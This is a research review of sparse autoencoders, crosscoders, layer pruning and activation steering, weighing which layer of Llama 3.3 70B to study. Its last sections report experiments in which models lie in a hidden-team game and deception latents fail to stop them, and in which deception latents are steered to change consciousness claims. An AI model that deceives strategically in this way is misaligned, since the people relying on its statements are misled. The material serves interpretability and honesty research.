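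Poduval and colleagues got mixed results on other tests. Residualized latents were usually better for detecting properties of texts, but in Pythia, ordinary latents were usually better for removing a misleading association while keeping useful information. A residualized SAE at layer 50 would show only what is new since the previous chosen layer, so describing everything the model represents at layer 50 would also require the earlier dictionaries.

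### Layer groups and routing

Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) tried a compromise between one SAE per layer and one for the whole model. In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, they grouped neighbouring layers of Pythia 160M whose activations point in similar directions, and trained one SAE for each group. Even a single SAE for 11 of the 12 layers reconstructed them almost as well as separate SAEs did. They excluded the last layer because its activations differed from those of all the other layers.

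They report that training was up to six times faster. The speedup presumably depends on using fewer activations from each layer, because Lawson and colleagues trained on every layer's activation for every token and found that a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute to train as a full set of separate ones.

In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) choose a layer separately for each token. A small network called a router adds up the token's activations from the middle half of Llama 3.2 1B's layers, scores each layer and passes the activation from the highest-scoring one to a shared SAE. With 64 active latents, the method found 22.5% more interpretable latents than a standard SAE at about three-quarters of the model's depth.

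A version that routed tokens at random sometimes found even more, though its advantage disappeared as the number of active latents grew. Training on a variety of layers may therefore explain some of the gain. Shi and colleagues also tried the standard SAE at only one layer, and a different layer might have come closer to the router's result.

### Evidence for cross-layer superposition

These methods show that layers share a lot of information, but not that models build features in pieces. Crosscoder latents grow gradually across layers, but this could be because later layers amplify features that are already complete. There is also little theory on this subject. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no published limit on how many features a model could store jointly across layers.

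Goodfire suspected cross-layer superposition when similar-looking latents had unequal effects in steering Llama 3 8B, but it did not report testing this explanation. Inaccurate latent directions or self-repair, both of which Goodfire mentioned in other contexts, could also explain the difference.

One could test these explanations by setting a latent to zero at layer 19 and using probes to measure the feature at later layers. If the feature is split across layers, later blocks should add about as much of it as in a normal run. If the cause is self-repair, they should add more. If the latent's direction is inaccurate, a better direction at the same layer should steer the model more reliably.

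The reconstruction errors of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B provide some indirect evidence. An SAE might leave an incomplete feature in its error until a later layer finishes it. Researchers looked for this using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb. When they replaced the errors at the last word with average values at all but the last two layers, the model scored 0.13, where 1 is its normal performance.

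They then restored some of the SAE latents to their values in a normal run. Restoring only a latent for plural subjects at layer 18 of 26 did not help, but restoring the 25 most important latents at that layer raised the score to about 0.6. Restoring a few latents at each of layers 16 to 21 brought it back to 1. So the errors seem to matter here mainly because later latents depend on them. The errors could contain unfinished parts of those latents' features or, equally, complete features that the SAEs at earlier layers missed.

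I think cross-layer superposition is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how common it is or how much of a typical feature at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B is still missing.

### The cost for Llama 3.3 70B

The table shows the estimated memory and computation each method needs for Llama 3.3 70B with 65,536 latents per dictionary, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates. The last column does not include running Llama itself.

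| Method | Layers | Parameters | Memory | Training operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer SAE | 1 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB | 6 billion |
| Multi-layer SAE | 80 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB | 515 billion |
| Crosscoder | 8 | 8.6 billion | 137 GB | 52 billion |
| Crosscoder | 80 | 86 billion | 1.4 TB | 515 billion |

A full crosscoder has as many parameters as 80 separate SAEs, but a developer can't save memory by training it one layer at a time, because every latent sums input from all the layers. Residualized SAEs allow layer-by-layer training. Poduval and colleagues warn that the maps between layers could take up a lot of storage in wider models. At Llama 3.3 70B's width, though, each map would have about 67 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as the SAE it accompanies.

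Nobody appears to have published a dictionary of any of these kinds for a 70-billion-parameter model. Gemma 2 9B is the largest model of publicly known size in the studies above. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, but its crosscoders compare the middle layers of two models rather than different depths of one. Anthropic has trained cross-layer transcoders, a related method, for Claude models of undisclosed size, so a dictionary for a model of comparable size may exist privately.

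An eight-layer crosscoder looks affordable for a well-funded group. Training one on every fifth layer from 25 to 60 would take about 160 billion operations per token, including running Llama up to layer 60, compared with 96 billion for layer 50 alone.

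## What happens when layers are changed or removed

Probes and dictionaries describe what a layer contains, but researchers have to change a layer to find out how much the model's output depends on it. They have deleted whole layers, removed single latents and added steering directions at different depths. Most single layers are dispensable, and Llama 2 70B can lose about 40% of its layers and still answer multiple-choice questions. The steering experiments are less helpful for choosing a layer, because researchers have rarely steered the same behaviour at several depths.

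### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Deleting a layer means the residual stream skips it, so the next layer receives the vector without the deleted layer's update. In a second experiment, they swapped two neighbouring layers. They compared each model's predictions before and after the change on a million tokens of text, without retraining the model.

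When a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbor, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. That range evidently excludes the first layer, where either change was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers receive input unlike any they were trained on. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected prediction.

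Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so both layers must still do useful work in the wrong order. This somewhat supports the parallel processing that cross-layer superposition assumes, but it doesn't show that two blocks write pieces of the same feature, because blocks that write unrelated features could be swapped just as easily.

The model can do without any one of its middle layers, but this doesn't make them a poor place for an SAE. Deleting a layer removes only what that block adds to the residual stream, while an SAE trained on the stream decomposes the sum of everything added so far. Even if deleting `model.layers.50` from Llama 3.3 70B changed nothing, the stream at that point would still carry the output of 50 earlier blocks, and an SAE trained there could be just as useful.

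Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements of attention, neurons and the logit lens, and proposed four stages of processing:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The following layers build features from context, with little progress towards predicting the next token.
3. From about halfway, the model turns those features into predictions, with many components each contributing a little.
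4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing alternatives.

By this account, layer 50 of 80 is in the third stage and layer 33, where some researchers steer Llama 3.3 70B, is in the second. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap. The largest model they studied had 6.9 billion parameters, so the boundaries may be in different places in a model ten times larger.

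### Removing blocks of layers from Llama 2 70B

Small losses from deleting single layers can add up. If each deletion independently preserved 95% of a model's predictions, ten deletions would preserve only about 60%. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested how many layers can be removed at once from seven models, including Llama 2 70B, which is the same size as Llama 3.3 70B.

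To decide which n layers to remove, they looked for the block of n layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least. For the last token of a text, they compared the vector x entering the block with the vector y leaving it:

distance = (1/π) × arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over 10,000 texts, removed the block with the smallest average and connected the layers on either side. They then repaired some of the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text, a step they call healing.

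The smallest distances were mostly between deeper layers, except that the last layer changed the vector a lot. This suggested a simpler method, which removes layers starting from the second-to-last and working backwards. It did badly without healing, but after healing it worked almost as well as the first method.

Gromov and colleagues tested the pruned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 40–50% of the layers in Llama 2 70B, about 35% in Mistral 7B, about 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

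By contrast, scores on two reasoning tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (common sense), fell as soon as any layers were removed. Letting the model write out its reasoning on MMLU did not make its score more sensitive to pruning, so the length of the answer doesn't explain the difference. Gromov and colleagues suggest that earlier layers store knowledge and that deeper ones are needed for more complicated computation.

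Their distinction between knowledge and reasoning may be too neat. *FinerCut* (2024), another pruning paper, compared several methods on the smaller Llama 2 7B. The table shows the effect of removing 25% of that model's layers with a method the paper calls DeeperLayers, which appears to be Gromov and colleagues' method.

| Test | Original model | 25% of layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.1% | 44.4% |
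| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 76.2% | 49.2% |
| ARC-Easy (simple science questions) | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| HellaSwag | 66.5% | 54.7% |
| Average of eight tests | 62.8% | 50.4% |

MMLU was the least affected of these tests, while accuracy on simple science questions fell by almost a third. Gromov and colleagues had found that BoolQ accuracy held up as well as MMLU accuracy, but here it fell to chance. *FinerCut* may have skipped the healing step, which could explain the difference. Either way, an MMLU score alone is weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge.

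### What pruning implies for layers 33 to 50

The simpler pruning method always removes a block that ends just before the last layer, so we can roughly calculate when it removes a given layer. With layers numbered from 0, as in `model.layers.50`, removing 40% of an 80-layer model removes layers 47 to 78, and removing half removes layers 39 to 78. The block reaches layer 50 when about 36% of the layers are removed and layer 33 when 57.5% are.

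Llama 2 70B still did well on MMLU with about 40% of its layers removed. After healing, its last layer could therefore produce the right answer from the stream after layer 46. Performance collapsed when between 40% and 50% of the layers were removed, or slightly more with the simpler method. So a model seems to need the layers up to about 40 or 46 for this task, and the 30 or so after that contribute little.

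This agrees well with the logit lens results for the same model, in which the right English word first appeared around layer 41. Both methods depend on whether the end of the model can use an intermediate state. The probes for places and dates, which don't depend on this, improved steadily over the first 40 layers. The knowledge needed for MMLU may therefore be present at layer 33 in a form that the last layer can't turn into an answer.

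On this evidence, a dictionary at layer 50 should capture most of what the model needs for factual multiple-choice questions, while one at layer 33 would show an earlier stage of the computation. The evidence also suggests that both layers miss part of the computation in mathematics problems, since removing later layers immediately hurts performance on them. Nobody has repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained for much longer than Llama 2. Gromov and colleagues suspect that heavily trained models have less redundancy.

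### Removing single latents

A smaller intervention removes one latent and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. It is hard to know what effect to expect, because there is no obvious number to check for a latent labelled "irony". Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by studying latents that stand for a single word, such as "Tuesday". Removing such a latent should lower the score the model gives that word.

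They examined 3.9 million latents from public dictionaries for six models with up to 9 billion parameters. One of their detection rules looks at the 20 tokens on which a latent is most active. At least 60% of them must be the same word, the strongest activation must exceed the second-strongest by at least 30% of its own value, and the token must be a complete word. For the ablation experiments they used another rule, which needs no text. It compares a latent's direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and calculates how far the best match is ahead of the next:

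gap = (best cosine similarity − second-best) / best

If a latent has a similarity of 0.6 to "Tuesday" and 0.3 to "Wednesday", the gap is 0.5. A latent qualifies if its gap is among the top 1% in its layer and its best similarity is above 0.2.

To remove a latent that stood for a single word, Cho and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active. They then let the model continue and measured how much that word's score changed. For comparison, they removed randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary that were about equally active but didn't stand for a single word. They ran this test at nearly every layer for seven combinations of model and dictionary, 208 layers in all. In 178 of them, removing single-word latents lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the comparison latents, after a correction for the number of tests.

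| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant effect | Latents with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

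BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. The last column is explained below.

This result is partly expected. The latents qualified because their directions resemble a word's input embedding, and in the Gemma models the same matrix also produces the output scores, so subtracting such a direction close to the output lowers the word's score almost by construction. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents with others that were equally well aligned with an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. Lowering a word's score also need not make the model's prediction worse. A latent for "Tuesday" is active on the word "Tuesday", but the next word is usually not another "Tuesday".

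### Damage from early and late layers

The effect on the word's own score was larger in later layers. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers in the four sets of dictionaries for the two smaller Gemma models.

| Model and dictionaries | Change in the word's score, early | Change in the word's score, late | Disruption of later layers, early | Disruption of later layers, late |
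|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

The right half of the table shows how much the removal changed the word's logit lens readout at later layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that early deletions disturb later layers, while late deletions change the output directly.

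Part of the second pattern may arise because early latents have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first quarter has around 22 later layers and one in the last quarter has about three. If the disruption is a sum over all later layers, early latents would score seven to nine times higher even if early and late latents disturbed each later layer by the same amount. Only the first row of the table shows a larger ratio. An average per later layer would be a fairer comparison.

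Ranking layers by the effect of removing a latent would give opposite results on these two measures. The effect on the word's own score is larger in late layers, while the effect on the rest of the computation is larger in early ones, and neither peaks in the middle. But latents for single words are an extreme case. Most of what people want from a layer-50 dictionary, such as latents for topics or behaviours, has no single output word to check.

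### The influence of the dictionary

The last column of the first table shows the share of latents with "recovery", meaning that removing the latent at most doubled the word's rank in the logit lens at the same layer. High recovery suggests that the layer also represents the word in other ways. In Llama Scope, recovery was 96–98%, so removing one latent usually had little effect on the word's rank. Later layers can't have compensated for the removal, because the rank is measured before they run.

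Cho and colleagues found that a dictionary's family can affect its share of single-word latents more than the size of the model does. Within one group of dictionaries, the share fell about tenfold from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. It differed by a factor of 46 between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are similar in size but have dictionaries from different families.

The factor of 46 is probably too high. It comes from the rule based on activations, and almost no Llama Scope latents qualify under it. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama Scope's developers converted the dictionaries after training. Under the rule based on directions, 0.27% of Llama Scope latents qualify, compared with 0.26–0.96% in Gemma 2 9B, depending on the layer. The two families of dictionaries also describe different models, so any real difference could come from the models themselves.

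The better evidence comes from pairs of dictionaries for the same model. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant at 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK dictionaries but at only 9 of 26 with Gemma Scope. When Cho and colleagues matched 627 latents by word, removing the BatchTopK latent disrupted later layers more than removing its Gemma Scope match. The activation function alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a controlled comparison of two activation functions at one layer gave the opposite result. The other possible explanations are the training data, dictionary width and other details of training.

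Comparing depths therefore requires dictionaries from the same family at every layer. Goodfire's dictionary is not from any of the families that Cho and colleagues tested at full depth, so finding out whether its latents are necessary for a behaviour requires removing them and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### Why steering strength has to change with depth

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, so unlike deletion, it requires choosing how much to add. The same amount can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another, because residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. Lad and colleagues found that MLP updates grow towards the final layers in all 11 models they measured.

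The learning rates in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) suggest how large this effect is. Yap trained nine SAEs at four depths of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer model, and scaled the learning rates inversely with the length of the activations. If the scaling was exact, activations were 1.5 times as long around layer 14 as around layer 6, 3 times as long around layer 22, and 3.75 times as long around layer 34.

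The next table shows the effect of adding a steering vector of length 15 at right angles to the activation. It uses these ratios and an arbitrary activation length of 20 at the first depth.

| Layer | Length of the activation | Change of direction | Length needed for a change of 37° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 37° | 15 |
| 14 | 30 | 27° | 22.5 |
| 22 | 60 | 14° | 45 |
| 34 | 75 | 11° | 56.25 |

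The angle matters because each part of a block normalises the vector before using it, which brings long and short activations to about the same length. The same steering vector turns the activation less than a third as far at layer 34 as at layer 6. Someone who used a length of 15 at every layer might conclude that late layers are harder to steer, when they had only steered those layers more weakly.

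Multiplying the strength by the length of the activation is a sensible first correction, but it doesn't make two layers fully comparable. A vector added at layer 6 stays in the stream while the rest of the stream grows. If no block amplifies or removes it, it changes the stream's direction by only 11° at layer 34, exactly as much as adding the same vector there would. But the early intervention has also influenced all the layers in between. Adding 56.25 at layer 34 instead gives the last few layers a much stronger push than the early intervention ever would.

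Another option is to add each latent at its normal strength. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses the latent's average activation on examples that the model answered correctly. For questions about social bias, this gave 0.26 for a latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.15 for one at layer 25. The two latents respond to different things, so depth may not explain the difference, but a single strength would not have suited both.

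A layer tested at an unsuitable steering strength could look useless even if it was the best one. When Cho and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 46% to 60% at the normal strength. At twice that strength, the rate fell to 7.5% as the model broke down.

Published steering strengths can also be hard to convert into lengths relative to the activation. Yap reports a successful intervention at 12.8 times the "residual stream RMS norm". The steering vector was about 28% as long as the activation if that phrase means the typical size of one of the activation's 2,048 numbers, but 12.8 times as long if it means the length of the whole activation.

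### Steering at different depths

Goodfire's preference for steering around the middle layers is plausible, but the published comparisons don't test it well. Lad and colleagues divide a model's layers into four stages. They cite earlier steering and patching experiments on sentiment, truth and simple functions, where the effects peaked in the second stage, before the halfway point. If that held for an 80-layer model, the best layers for steering would be somewhat earlier than layer 40, and layer 33 would be a better candidate than layer 50.

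AxBench, a benchmark for steering that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests SAEs at two layers of each model. A language model rates every steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three:

rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

In AxBench, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the total zero. This penalises steering that is too strong or too weak. SAEs scored much lower than asking the model to mention the concept. But AxBench used the same steering strength for all latents, and it tested only two layers, which is too few to locate a peak.

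Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that this result was unfair to SAEs. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, from 100 to 575. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but remained worse than prompting.

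Jørgensen and Hansen tested layers 17 and 32 of a 42-layer model, at 40% and 76% depth. They chose layer 32 because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the model. They developed the whole method there, then picked layer 17 arbitrarily to see whether it would also work earlier. This is a good test of the method but a poor comparison of depths, since any advantage of layer 32 could come from tuning. They also tested no layer between 40% and 76% depth, the range that includes layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

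Yap's study of the 35-billion-parameter model covers more depths, but Yap steered at only some of them. For each of five traits, such as autonomy or deference, Yap compared pairs of prompts, one that should bring out the trait and one that should suppress it. Yap then steered only at the layer of the dictionary whose latents differed most between the two.

| Trait | Layer of 40 | Accuracy of the probe (R²) | Result of steering |
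|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.87 | Strong effect |
| Tool use | 21 | 0.79 | Moderate effect |
| Deference | 15 | 0.74 | Effect within a narrow range of strengths |
| Persistence | 23 | 0.56 | Failed |
| Risk-taking | 21 | 0.80 | Failed |

With autonomy steering, the model asked the user for help 0.12 times per task instead of 1.04, and took other actions, such as running code, 2.10 times instead of 0.30. All the chosen layers are between 38% and 58% depth, where the differences between prompts were easiest to detect. Yap never steered at the early and late layers, so the results don't show where steering works best. The early dictionaries were also smaller and less sparse than the others, which could have affected the choice of layers.

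Steering worked for one of the two traits at layer 21 and failed for the other, although both used the same dictionary and their probes were almost equally accurate. A failed steering attempt at one layer is therefore weak evidence against that layer, since another direction there may work. Comparing layers fairly would require testing many concepts, so that a few bad directions don't decide the result.

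*CorrSteer* covers nearly every layer of two smaller models. At each layer, it picks the latent whose activity is most strongly associated with correct answers. One version steers with all of these latents, and another keeps only those that improve results on a validation set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of layers whose latents passed this check depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Layers kept, of 31 |
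|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 27 |
| MMLU | 24 |
| Questions about social bias, with enough context to answer | 17 |
| Questions about social bias, without enough context | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 5 |

The results show no sign of a narrow range of layers that works for everything. But if the check requires no minimum improvement, a useless latent would pass it about half the time, so 14 or 17 layers out of 31 is roughly what we would expect by chance. The counts for refusal and MMLU are harder to explain by chance.

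In Gemma 2 2B, steering with one latent at every layer raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%, compared with 53.0% for the single best latent. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 54% to 40%, though results varied greatly between runs. Cho and colleagues didn't test an equal number of latents at one layer, so the advantage on MMLU might come from using several layers or just from using more latents.

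These studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen steered every token, while *CorrSteer* starts at the last token of the prompt. Yap found that steering autonomy only while the model wrote its reply had no effect, though the same vector worked well when it was also applied to the prompt. This difference alone could make a layer look better in one study than in another.

So the evidence is compatible with the claim that the middle layers are best for steering, but doesn't establish it. A direct test on Llama 3.3 70B would not need any new SAEs. For each concept, a researcher could get a steering direction at every layer by taking the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Testing 50 concepts with 20 instructions and 10 steering strengths at every fifth layer would take 160,000 short replies. The researcher could then choose the best strength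 at each layer using half of the instructions and compare the layers on the other half.

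## What users of the layer-50 dictionary have found

Researchers have used Goodfire's dictionary to steer Llama 3.3 70B, to look for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned versions of the model, and to sort large collections of text. The dictionary has worked best for sorting text, and attempts to control deception with it have given conflicting results. Of the studies below, only McKenzie and colleagues' compared steering at layer 50 with steering at another layer, and they preferred the other layer.

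### Steering at layer 33 with latents from layer 50

McKenzie and colleagues studied what models do when steering pushes them off topic. They asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added the direction of an unrelated latent at every token of the reply. In one case, steering with a latent for human body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing and sitting. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, although the steering was still on.

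They picked the latents at random after excluding abstract ones and any that the question itself activates. For each latent, they set the steering strength so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the model explicitly started over. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 replies. The table shows how often a steered model restarted and improved its answer.

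| Model | Steered layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | Successful self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 46 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | 23 | Below 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | 12 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 9 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 15 | Below 1% |

McKenzie and colleagues caution that size, architecture or training could explain the gap between the models. The number of layers left after the intervention could also explain it, because Llama 3.3 70B had at least twice as many as any other model. They tried layers 22 and 34 in Gemma 2 27B and kept layer 22 because self-correction was more common there.

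One team found that steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 instead of layer 50 gave "higher-quality results". In *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay for AE Studio, where most of the team works, Hodgeson (2026) adds that replies were far less coherent with steering at layer 50. The team hypothesizes that intervening earlier leaves more layers to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it. They admit that they chose the layer after seeing results, which could bias the study, though they fixed it before the main ablation experiments. They give no figures for layer 50, so the size of the difference is unknown.

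This doesn't show that layer 33 is better for steering in general. Most people who steer a model want the change to last, but McKenzie and colleagues wanted to see the model resist and recover. If their hypothesis is right, a later layer might be better for lasting changes, because fewer layers remain to undo them. The incoherence at layer 50 could also have come from an unsuitable steering strength, and they don't say whether they calibrated the strength separately for that layer.

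The directions also work at layer 33, which is somewhat surprising because crosscoder results suggest that a feature's direction usually changes a lot with depth. The next 17 blocks may leave the added vector unchanged, so it reaches layer 50 as the direction the SAE learned there. Or the model may already use a similar direction at layer 33. The body-positions example shows that at least some latents keep their meaning when added 17 layers earlier.

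### What triggers the self-correction

Off-topic text in its own reply can make the model start over, even without steering. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the openings of derailed replies as its own. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Steering made recovery harder. With it on, the model restarted in only 2–3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped.

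It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. Across 447 self-corrections, its text scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 when it continued its own correction. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the steering, or just from the correction being more helpful to continue than the substitute passage.

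The team also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. The share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

### The 26 latents and the layer of their removal

To find latents involved in self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with the answer to a different question and searched for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26 and set them to zero while steering. As a control, they did the same with random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

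| Latents removed | Replies | With a restart | With a successful restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 latents | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random latents (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The effect is specific to the 26 latents, but most of the self-correction remains without them. They also don't form a clear mechanism, since eight of them were more active on on-topic text and the labels include "Technical term definition transitions". On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered successful self-correction from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of only about 12 replies to 9.

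The paper doesn't settle at which layer they removed the latents. Its appendix uses the same layer symbol, ℓ, for both operations. With A for the activations and d for the latent's direction:

steering: A_ℓ ← A_ℓ + strength × d

removal: A_ℓ ← A_ℓ − (encoder's reading of A_ℓ) × d

Taken literally, this means they applied an encoder trained on layer 50 to activations from layer 33. They may instead have steered at layer 33 and removed the latents at layer 50. That would be sound, because the encoder would get the kind of activations it was trained on, including the effects of the steering.

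An encoder can misread an earlier layer even if the feature is there. Suppose that a latent has encoder weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −3, and that an off-topic reply produces the activation (5, 0) at layer 50:

5 − 3 = 2, so the latent is active

If the activation points the same way at layer 33 but is only 60% as long, it is (3, 0):

3 − 3 = 0, so the latent looks inactive

Removing it then has no effect. If the model uses the direction (1, 0) for something else at layer 33, the encoder could also falsely detect an off-topic reply. These errors are plausible because the layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small worked badly at other layers.

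The random-latent control is weak evidence that the encoder read the right layer, because if it had misread the activations, the 26 latents should have had no special connection to self-correction. Repeating the removal at both layers would determine whether it read the right one.

### Deception latents in a game of lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception can stop a model from lying. The paper uses a game resembling Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden teams. The model reads an invented transcript in which it secretly leads one team, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably make the model lose, and nobody enforces the rule against lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

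Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play a version of a game with teams of snails and slugs, and changed its latents through Goodfire's online tool. The model led the slugs but claimed to be a snail. They tried more than 100 latents related to deception, and none stopped it from lying. It kept claiming to be a snail even with the latent "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 or +1. By contrast, turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

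DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't report how often the model lied at each setting. If a latent had reduced lying from 100% to 80% of games, the model would still have lied in five out of five games about a third of the time. They also found that most deception latents stayed inactive during lies, but their listed examples come from Gemma Scope, not the layer-50 dictionary.

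### Deception latents and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) got a large effect with the same dictionary in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. One of their six latents has the same label about tactical deception. They told Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

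In each trial, they changed two to four latents for deception and roleplay together. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the latents at −0.6 to −0.4, and in 16% with them at +0.4 to +0.6. Changing single latents had similar effects. When the conversation began with a task about Roman history or ideas about consciousness, or with no opening task, the model never claimed to have experiences, whether they turned the latents up or down. So turning the latents down doesn't simply make the model agree with everything.

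Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims to have experiences were roleplay, turning up the roleplay latents should produce more such claims. They suggest that the model may instead be playing a role when it denies having experiences, though they don't conclude that it is conscious. To support this suggestion, they steered the same latents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.

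That support is weaker than it looks, because comparing turning the latents up with turning them down doesn't show whether turning them down made the model more truthful than it is without steering. Their main results also include no random latents. Turning up Goodfire's pirate latent, which has nothing to do with dishonesty, made the model get facts wrong too. A control like the one for the 26 latents would show how much of the gap comes from strong steering in general.

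Negative values are also hard to interpret, because the ReLU in the encoder keeps a latent from going below zero in ordinary text. A label describes texts in which the latent is active, so it doesn't show what −0.6 times the latent's direction represents in the model. It could represent honesty, or something unrelated. The same applies to the settings of −1 in the snail game.

### Why the two results differ

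The same steering can have very different effects on an answer's probability, depending on how probable the answer already was. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative) by 4.

| Situation (made-up values) | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying yes to the consciousness question | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
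| Lying in the game | 8 | 99.97% | 4 | 98% |

The steering would seem to have a strong effect in one study and almost none in the other. The game gives the model an obvious reason to lie, so part of the explanation could be that the steering was too weak to overcome it, even if ±1 is strong by the tool's standards. Goodfire also found that preventing a behaviour often requires changing several latents at once. But DeLeeuw and colleagues report that changing latents related to identity often made the model repeat itself incoherently, so it may not be possible to steer much harder.

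Wrong labels seem at least as likely. A latent that fires on stories about con artists may represent deception as a topic without being involved when the model itself deceives someone. This distinction hardly matters for bananas, because removing the topic also removes the behaviour. The model may also represent a false claim in a party game as a normal move rather than deception.

The training data could also have contributed. The dictionary was trained on chats with ordinary users, where a model seldom has to hide its team from other players, so it may have no latent for this kind of lie. Goodfire's removal of some latents is a less likely cause, since the harmful ones it removed mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crime.

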